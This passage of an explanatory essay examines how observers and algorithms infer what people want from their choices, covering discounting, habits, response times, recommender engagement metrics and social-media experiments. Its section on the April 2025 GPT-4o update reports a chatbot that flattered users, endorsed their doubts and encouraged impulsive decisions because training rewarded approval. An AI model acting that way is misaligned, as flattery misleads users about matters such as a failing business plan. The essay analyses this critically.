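With the badge in the model, each opening multiplies the odds by only 9/7, so the observer would need seventeen openings to become as confident as they were after three before. An evening when Ana reads despite the badge is much more informative. It divides the odds by three, which more than cancels the three openings and lowers the probability to 41 percent.

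More data won't help an observer who ignores the badge. After ten openings, he would put the odds that Ana prefers the feed at about a million to one, when they should be about twelve to one.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The noisily rational planner treats mistakes as random, so it does badly when someone keeps making the same one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a man who smokes every day while wishing he could quit. Random errors would not all go the same way, so an algorithm that assumes errors are random will infer that he prefers to smoke.

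Evans and colleagues built planners that allow for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

Evans and colleagues distinguished naive planners, who don't foresee their own changes of mind, from sophisticated ones, who do. In their example, a naive diner takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. A sophisticated diner takes a longer route to avoid the donuts. An observer who sees only the detour can't be sure of this explanation, because the diner may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route without knowing it was closed. Their algorithm therefore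 considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise, and calculates how probable each is given the route.

In one test, a diner went to a donut store on two of three trips and to a cafe on the other. An algorithm without hyperbolic discounting inferred that he preferred donuts. The full algorithm gave a 59 percent probability that he preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of 50 people who saw the same trips thought he did. Both figures are close to even, so they show that the algorithm was about as uncertain as people were, but not that either was right. In another experiment, 120 people who knew that the diner had gone to the cafe before gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

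Evans and colleagues compared their algorithm's inferences with human judgments because the diners were fictional and had no real preferences to check. They acknowledge that the field needs a better standard. Their algorithm treats the values a diner would have without discounting as his preferences, much as some economists replace a smoker's discount factor of 0.6 with 1. This may be the right choice, but the diner's route doesn't show that it is.

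Hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain Ana's evening either. The feed is just as quick to reach whether the badge is lit or not, so a planner that discounts only for delay predicts the same choice in both cases. To explain the difference, a planner needs a separate term for cues, such as Zhang and colleagues' κ.

### Why simplicity can't find the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that if nobody supplies the planner, an algorithm can't learn it along with the person's preferences, however much of her behavior it observes. They imagine an observer who knows the person's policy, a list of what she would do in every situation. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce her policy.

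Every reward function is compatible with Ana's behavior. For example, we could assume that she cares only about being cold, and that her planner ignores this reward function and outputs her actual policy. Together, these assumptions predict everything she does.

This planner looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation could be.

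| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs her policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and just behaves this way |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always gets it wrong |

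The proof has two steps. Suppose the simplest compatible explanation takes a program of 10,000 bits. First, applying its planner to its reward function gives Ana's policy, so adding a few instructions to that program produces a program for the policy. Second, a few more instructions construct any of the three explanations in the table from the policy. If the instructions added in both steps total 100 bits, each absurd explanation takes at most 10,100 bits, very close to the minimum.

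We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose Ana loves novels and the badge distracts her. We can also explain her behavior by reversing her reward function, so that she hates novels, and giving her a planner that reverses any reward function before acting on it. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

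The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character and all the others are very long, but only if they already knew the true explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is in each situation. People disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person may give different answers when the questions come in a different order. But the theorem is a problem even if they are wrong. If the sensible explanation were among the simplest, the absurd ones and the opposite of the sensible one would still be about as simple.

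Knowing how a person reaches a decision might help us infer what she wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a woman with a strong poker hand calls a bet by a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, we could check whether it calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, but only if we knew what the program's variables stood for. With a person, we would need to know what the activity in her brain represents, and research on dopamine and pleasure is partly an attempt to find out.

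### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge what others want must rely on shared normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives several examples: a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is not a good thing; moral values matter more than tastes; and we should leave out a person's unconscious prejudices when we work out what she wants.

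The rule "discount urges and keep goals" is also a normative assumption. Suppose the novel is worth 6 to Ana, and compare two models of her evening.

| Model | Value of the feed, badge off | Value of the feed, badge lit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The urge is an error | 3 | 3 | Adds 6 to the feed's pull when the badge is lit, then picks the stronger pull |
| The urge is a preference | 3 | 9 | Picks the more valuable option |

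Both models predict that Ana reads when the badge is off and opens the feed when it is lit. If we add noise with the choice formula, they still predict the same probabilities, so we can't learn which is right by watching her for longer. But when the badge is lit, reading is better for her by 3 according to the first model, and the feed is better by 3 according to the second.

Experiments could still tell us a lot about the urge, such as whether Ana opens the feed when she knows there is nothing on it. But as with evidence about dopamine, we need a further premise to conclude anything about what is good for her, and we can't get that premise from her behavior.

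The assumption also has exceptions. The rats that lacked sodium had an urge for salt before they had learned to value it, and the salt was good for them. The gambler who looks up the bus to the casino has a goal, and it may be bad for him.

Asking Ana what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because what she says is part of her behavior. A planner could make her consistently say the opposite of what she wants. It is sensible to ignore this possibility, but we do so by assuming that people are usually sincere and know something about themselves.

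Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a video recommender shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Each simulated viewer had five numbers representing preferences and five representing irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. A system that was given all ten numbers and designed to get videos watched to the end succeeded 77 percent of the time, but left viewers worse off than if they had done something else. When a system instead picked the videos closest to viewers' preferences, they watched only 46 percent of them to the end but were better off.

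In the simulation, the two sets of numbers affect what viewers watch in exactly the same way. Gorman and Armstrong stipulated that only the preferences affect how well off the viewers are. Someone who knew only what the viewers watched could not have worked out which five numbers were the preferences.

### How people allow for habits

In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether people allow for habits when they explain what someone does. Participants read about a man starting a new job. His colleagues have warned him that his office door jams if he turns the knob counterclockwise, but he turns it that way and traps a co-worker inside for the day. The table shows how 41 people explained this.

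| Explanation | Knobs at his home turn counterclockwise | Knobs at his home turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to turning knobs this way | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
| He wanted to trap his co-worker | 1 | 5 |

When a habit could explain the act, almost nobody took it as a sign of what the man wanted. Another group blamed him less in that case, giving an average rating of 48 out of 100 instead of 69. However, even when habit couldn't explain the act, only five people thought he wanted to trap his co-worker. Participants presumably knew that few people would want to do this on their first day, and that seems to have influenced their answers more than the habit did. Participants also didn't rate how much the man wanted anything, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how they judge desires.

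People seem to assume that others are acting on a plan unless something draws their attention to a habit. In another of Gershman and colleagues' experiments, participants watched a commuter take the same route home two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Of those who saw two trips, 94 percent predicted that he would take the shortcut, as did 86 percent of those who saw eight. But in an earlier study of virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened. Someone who makes the same mistake about Ana would assume that she unlocked her phone because she wanted to check something.

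Gershman and colleagues left to later research the question of whether people also allow for Pavlovian responses, which would include cue-triggered urges. The people who attributed a diner's choice of donuts to temptation made some allowance of this kind, but the temptation in that experiment came from being near the store, not from a cue like the badge.

### What fast choices mean

A theory that adds up desires requires a measure of their strength, but a single choice shows only which option a person preferred. The time taken to choose can indicate how strong the preference was, because people tend to hesitate between options that are close in value. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) report in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* that people take another person's faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference.

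Several recent papers present algorithms that use the same idea. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times take almost no effort to collect and can reduce the number of choices an algorithm needs. The standard account of how people decide is the drift-diffusion model, in which a marker starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each option. The marker drifts toward the better option's boundary at a speed equal to the difference in value, v, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses an option when the marker reaches that option's boundary.

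A choice of the better option counts as +1 and a choice of the worse one as −1. If each boundary is half a unit from the starting point and the noise has a standard size, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly 2v.

| Difference in value (v) | Chooses the better option | Average time | Average choice ÷ average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.190 | 4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.121 | 8 |

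The difference in value doubles, but the percentages in the second column are hard to tell apart without a lot of data. The ratio in the last column also doubles, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) bases its estimates on a ratio of this kind. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system given only choices can't adapt to every new kind of person, and that adding response times removes this obstacle if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

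People whose choices depend on cues may not decide that way. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times to learn how strong preferences are, but acknowledges that the link is complicated. In another version of the doorknob experiment, participants expected the man to turn the knob the wrong way if he acted immediately and the right way if he hesitated. They took speed as a sign of habit, not of a strong preference.

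If Ana grabs her phone the moment the badge lights up, a drift-diffusion algorithm will infer from her speed that she strongly prefers the feed, but an observer who thinks she is acting from habit will infer almost nothing about her preferences. Her response time measures, at best, how strongly she was moved to act, which is desire in Heathwood's behavioral sense. It doesn't show how much the feed appeals to her.

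### How wrong a planner can be

Every planner simplifies how people decide, so it matters how much a small error in the planner affects the inferred reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes earlier proofs that a wrong planner almost always leads to a wrong reward function. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can, in some settings, cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward function. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong planners caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the planners improved.

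*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes to learn the connection between behavior and reward functions from examples in which both are known. This is possible with simulated agents, because a programmer chose what they value. To produce examples from evenings like Ana's, someone would first have to decide whether satisfying an urge is good for her.

Another kind of mistake fades with experience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a movie fan who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If an observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices will shrink toward zero, the observer can learn which option is best for her, but no algorithm is guaranteed to learn how much better it is. If her choices instead come to follow the noisily rational formula,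 the observer can recover the relative values of all the options from how often she picks each one, because she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

In both cases, experience brings the person's behavior into line with what she values. But an urge may return every time the badge lights up, no matter how often the feed has disappointed her.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a bias that never fades. Suppose the feed is worth opening 30 percent of the time, but Ana always mistakes half of her dull visits for good ones. Then 65 percent of her visits seem good to her (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65). If she learns only from these impressions, she will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose feed is good 65 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove this for a standard model of learning. In their simulations, programs that had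 seen up to 800 of a person's actions did no better than chance at telling whether she was biased.

An observer who can intervene may do better. A person with confirmation bias overlooks more failures the more confident she already is. If an experimenter makes an option fail every time, an unbiased person soon gives it up, while someone with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 failures in a row were enough to distinguish the two types fairly reliably. The test can miss a fixed bias like the one in Ana's example.

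Biechy and colleagues warn that so many failures would drive real users away, that nobody should fabricate outcomes, and that finding a bias doesn't by itself make anyone better off. The test could also mistake an urge triggered by a cue for a belief. If Ana kept opening an empty feed because of the badge, she would look like someone who believed the feed was good, even if she knew every visit was dull.

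### Language models as observers

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) examined whether a language model could infer someone's preferences from her choices well enough to advise her, and assumed that those choices reveal what she prefers. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, are more cautious about choices, and list habits and impulses among the things an observer has to separate from a person's intentions. Even deliberate choices are hard to interpret, because the options differ in so many ways. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably does so because she likes small classes, not because Brown comes first in the alphabet. A standard statistical model has no basis for favoring the first explanation, but a language model has learned from human writing which reasons are plausible.

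Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condense them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for movies. They then explained each person's choices using only those ten dimensions. About 450 people each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and about as many people chose between movies. The language model's dimensions predicted choices the algorithm had not been given better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the movies.

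Some participants could also remove inferences about themselves that they thought were wrong. This improved predictions by another 4.5 points for the dilemmas but not for the movies. Yet people preferred the descriptions of their taste in movies that reflected their corrections. They may have been wrong about what they like, or the descriptions may have been accurate and their choices may have depended partly on something other than what they like.

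The same gap can appear in language models' choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated several models' preferences from their answers to questions, then had them play games for money. In every game, the models took more for themselves than their answers had suggested.

Predicting someone's choices is an odd test of whether an algorithm has identified what is good for them. If Ana opens the feed whenever the notification badge is lit, an algorithm that takes the badge into account will predict her behavior better than one that ignores it, whether or not the feed does her any good.

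Language models might still help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Human writing is full of judgments about other people's urges, habits and goals, so a model trained on it has probably learned many of the normative assumptions people share. It may also have learned their disagreements and their tendency to see a plan where there is only a habit. If we told such a model that Ana had opened the feed three times with the badge lit, it might well answer that she had wanted to read and got distracted. That would be a reasonable guess, but it would rely on a view about distractions the model had learned from other people, not from Ana.

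## What recommender systems and chatbots learn from users

The company that runs Ana's feed picks something it can record, such as how long she looks at a post. It trains a program, called a recommender system, to predict that measure, and shows her the posts with the highest predicted values. Chatbot developers do something similar when they reward a model for answers that people rate highly. In both cases, what the company records largely determines which of a person's desires the system serves.

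### What each signal picks up

Most feeds rely on engagement, meaning what people do with a post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. A person may linger because a tweet absorbs her or because it caught her eye. Engagement can even be a sign of failure, as in an experiment Gorman and Armstrong cite, where some people clicked because they couldn't find the information they were looking for. A system designed to maximize clicks would have made their search harder.

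Companies can also ask people what they like. Netflix once ran a competition to predict its customers' ratings of DVDs, but it later based recommendations on engagement, and eventually on whether customers stayed. According to Franklin and colleagues, developers have largely given up on ratings because ratings predict behavior less well. That justifies giving up on them only if the aim is to predict behavior.

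The table shows what each signal mainly measures and which theory of well-being a company would have to accept to conclude that a higher score means a better life.

| Signal | What it mainly picks up | Theory it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and watch time | Anything that moves a person, including urges and habits | All behavioral desires count |
| Return visits | A lasting interest, or a response to a notification | Lasting desires count for more |
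| Thumbs up | Pleasure or approval on receiving something | Hedonism, or a theory based on attraction |
| Side-by-side ratings | Which of two answers appeals more on reading them | A theory based on attraction |
| Stated preferences | What a person endorses, or would like to want | Endorsed desires count |
| Judgments after a delay | Satisfaction or regret once the results are in | Informed desires count |

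Milli and colleagues mention a system that uses the timing of return visits to judge whether recommendations match people's considered preferences. A return visit may be better evidence of these preferences than a click, because the person has had time to think, provided the company didn't prompt the visit. Ana comes back whenever the badge lights up, so her visits are evidence of a considered preference only if the company leaves out the ones it prompted.

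Side-by-side ratings have a different weakness, because the answer a person prefers on reading it may be of no use to her tomorrow.

### Two systems sharing control

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how engagement can rise while welfare falls, even if a company wants only to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

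In their model, an impulsive system and a deliberate system share control of a person who is scrolling through posts. If a post hooks the impulsive system, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the deliberate system decides. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of a post to the deliberate system while she is still interested.
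- W is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each post, that she is still interested.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While she is interested, she sees 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she can't leave until a post fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each costs her W. So if she opens the app:

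average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare from a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Posts | q | p | Average length | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Moreish posts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Very moreish posts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

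A company that tried either of the first two changes would see visits grow from 10 posts to 14. It couldn't tell from the length of a visit that one change had raised her welfare by 2 and the other had lowered it by 4. If it then made the posts even more moreish, visits would keep getting longer until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

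Moreishness isn't always bad, because posts that hook people may also be better. If v rises by 0.4 times p, welfare is highest when p is 0.5. A visit is then worth 6 to her, compared with 5 when p is 0.

The model understates how much the feed can harm Ana. It assumes that only her deliberate system opens the app, so she would stop using a feed that harmed her on balance. But the badge can get her to open it on impulse. With very moreish posts, she would then see 19 of them on average and lose 4 points per visit, while the company's data would show her as its most engaged user.

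Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the deliberate system's preferences as the person's actual ones. Data about visits couldn't establish this assumption, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. By making it, they also assume an answer to a question that divides desire theorists. Their model counts every post in the second phase as a loss, even if the user finds it appealing and enjoys it, whereas Heathwood would count her enjoyment in its favor.

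### What people say about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement ranking shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

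The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
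| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the latest tweets, so these results don't show that engagement generally conflicts with what people say they want, though it did for political tweets. An infuriating tweet may hold people's attention even if they don't want more like it, much as a cue can draw someone toward food she doesn't expect to enjoy. But the study didn't measure cue-triggered wanting, and people might also linger on such tweets because they think they ought to know what the other side is saying.

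Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Another version broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. That version relies on a view about what is good for society as well as on what users want.

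The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A company with millions of tweets to choose from might find polite ones from the other side that people would welcome.

### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment comparing people's social media use with their own plans for it. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and recorded the time each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

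For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than people who had not received the offer. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that use today increases use later. The term covers more than the automatic responses psychologists call habits.

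Other participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and usually couldn't be lifted on the spot. 89 percent chose to set limits, and use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which suggests they didn't expect always to do what they most wanted.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. In their first paper on the experiment, *Digital Addiction* (2021), they also say that people are only partly aware of these problems. This is another reason to doubt Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the deliberate system can predict how a visit will go.

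How much the extra 48 minutes matter depends on the theory of welfare. If endorsed desires count, people lose most of an hour a day to something they hadn't planned to do. But the participants hardly felt better when they used their phones less. The payments improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The time limits had an even smaller effect on the index, which could have been due to chance. In a 2025 study by Allcott and other researchers, staying off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks improved a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. A hedonist could therefore conclude that overuse does people little harm.

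People can also overuse something that is good for them on the whole. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, but they also cite estimates that a single platform can be worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its users. These dollar figures are based on the assumption that what people would pay measures their welfare. The experiment also took place before short videos became so popular, and its participants were not typical of American adults.

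### A chatbot that pleased its users too much

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers train such a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

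Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model, and their ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage all looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it because users liked it, but later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. But the case shows that even sincere approval can be a poor guide to what people want. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her business plan is sound. It tells her that the plan is brilliant, and she is delighted and presses thumbs up. Her rating records that she feels satisfied, but her desire to know whether the plan is sound is still unsatisfied.

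Unlike Ana, whose urge may involve wanting without liking, this woman likes what she gets. Her pleasure therefore counts on a theory based on attraction, and the harm has to lie in what she misses and in what happens when she invests her savings. A theory of informed desires allows a more direct explanation, which is that she wouldn't want such praise if she knew how the chatbot came to give it.

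In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If the woman rated the answer a year later, after her business had failed, she would probably rate it lower. But a delay helps only if she finds out what she didn't know. If she never starts the business, she may remember the conversation fondly. Franklin and colleagues also point out that recommender systems can change people's preferences by changing their behavior, so a user's approval after a year may partly reflect preferences the system has created.

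### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines that tell their models to look beyond immediate approval. OpenAI revised its guidelines, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not only their instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally or aiming for immediate approval, and also against the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants.

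Under the Model Spec, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what he would decide "as a decision the user has already made". This partly resembles Sidgwick's and Railton's theories, because the model uses the person's informed desires to decide what to tell him, but his actual decision determines what it does. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

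*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, distinguishes what a user asks for from the deeper goals behind the request. If someone asks Claude to fix one bug, for example, Claude should also mention others it notices, because the person probably wants the whole program to work. The constitution lists users' well-being separately. Claude should give weight to their "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives.

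Askell and colleagues list well-being separately, which leaves room for the objective list theorists' view that something can be good for a person who would never want it. The passage Mowshowitz quotes is closer to a desire theory, because it refers only to what the user would think on reflection. The two may differ little in practice. Suppose Ana says she hopes to finish her novel, then asks for a summary of her feed. Under either set of guidelines, it seems a chatbot could mention the novel but should write the summary if she still wanted it.

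Both documents describe what the companies intend. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as they hope.

### The case against correcting people

Companies that discount some clicks have to decide which ones, and they may be wrong. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, self-control problems added more than 100 minutes of use a day for 13 percent of people but less than 10 minutes for 22 percent. A company that cut everyone's use by the average of 31 percent would take 48 minutes a day from a typical user. If she belonged to the second group, she would have wanted to keep at least 38 of them. A company that thinks it knows better than its users can also find reasons to discount whatever is inconvenient for it.

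Asking people what they want avoids some of this, but they may describe the person they would like to be. More than half of Allcott and colleagues' participants said they used their phones too much, yet fewer than a quarter were interested in setting limits. Most people did use the limits the researchers offered, but only after the researchers had guided them through choosing limits that matched their stated ideals. Franklin and colleagues add that answers depend on the question's wording, and that a weak wish about one's own desires shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. A man who vaguely thinks he should watch more documentaries may be better off with the comedies he loves.

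A time limit that the user sets herself is less paternalistic than a correction by the company. If Ana could turn off the badge from seven until ten, nobody else would have to decide whether her urge counts. The setting would still let her earlier choice override her later one, but she would be free to leave the badge on.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They say that preferences fail to capture the content of people's values, and that people may be unable to rank all their options because they can't compare the value of some of them. They propose aligning a system with standards that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects could agree on. A good doctor, for example, neither prescribes whatever a patient asks for nor calculates what would satisfy most of the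 patient's desires. OpenAI's new guidelines are similar in that OpenAI expects models to follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

This is a good argument against training a system to maximize a score based on preferences, but not against desire theories of well-being, because a standard for how an assistant should act isn't an account of what makes a person's life go well. Such a standard can also be useful before anyone has settled what does. People with different theories of welfare could agree that a chatbot shouldn't call a bad business plan brilliant. They would find it harder to agree on whether a feed may light up Ana's phone while she is reading. Some of them think the feed's news is good for her whenever she wants it, and others think it is good for her only if she would be glad of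 the interruption.
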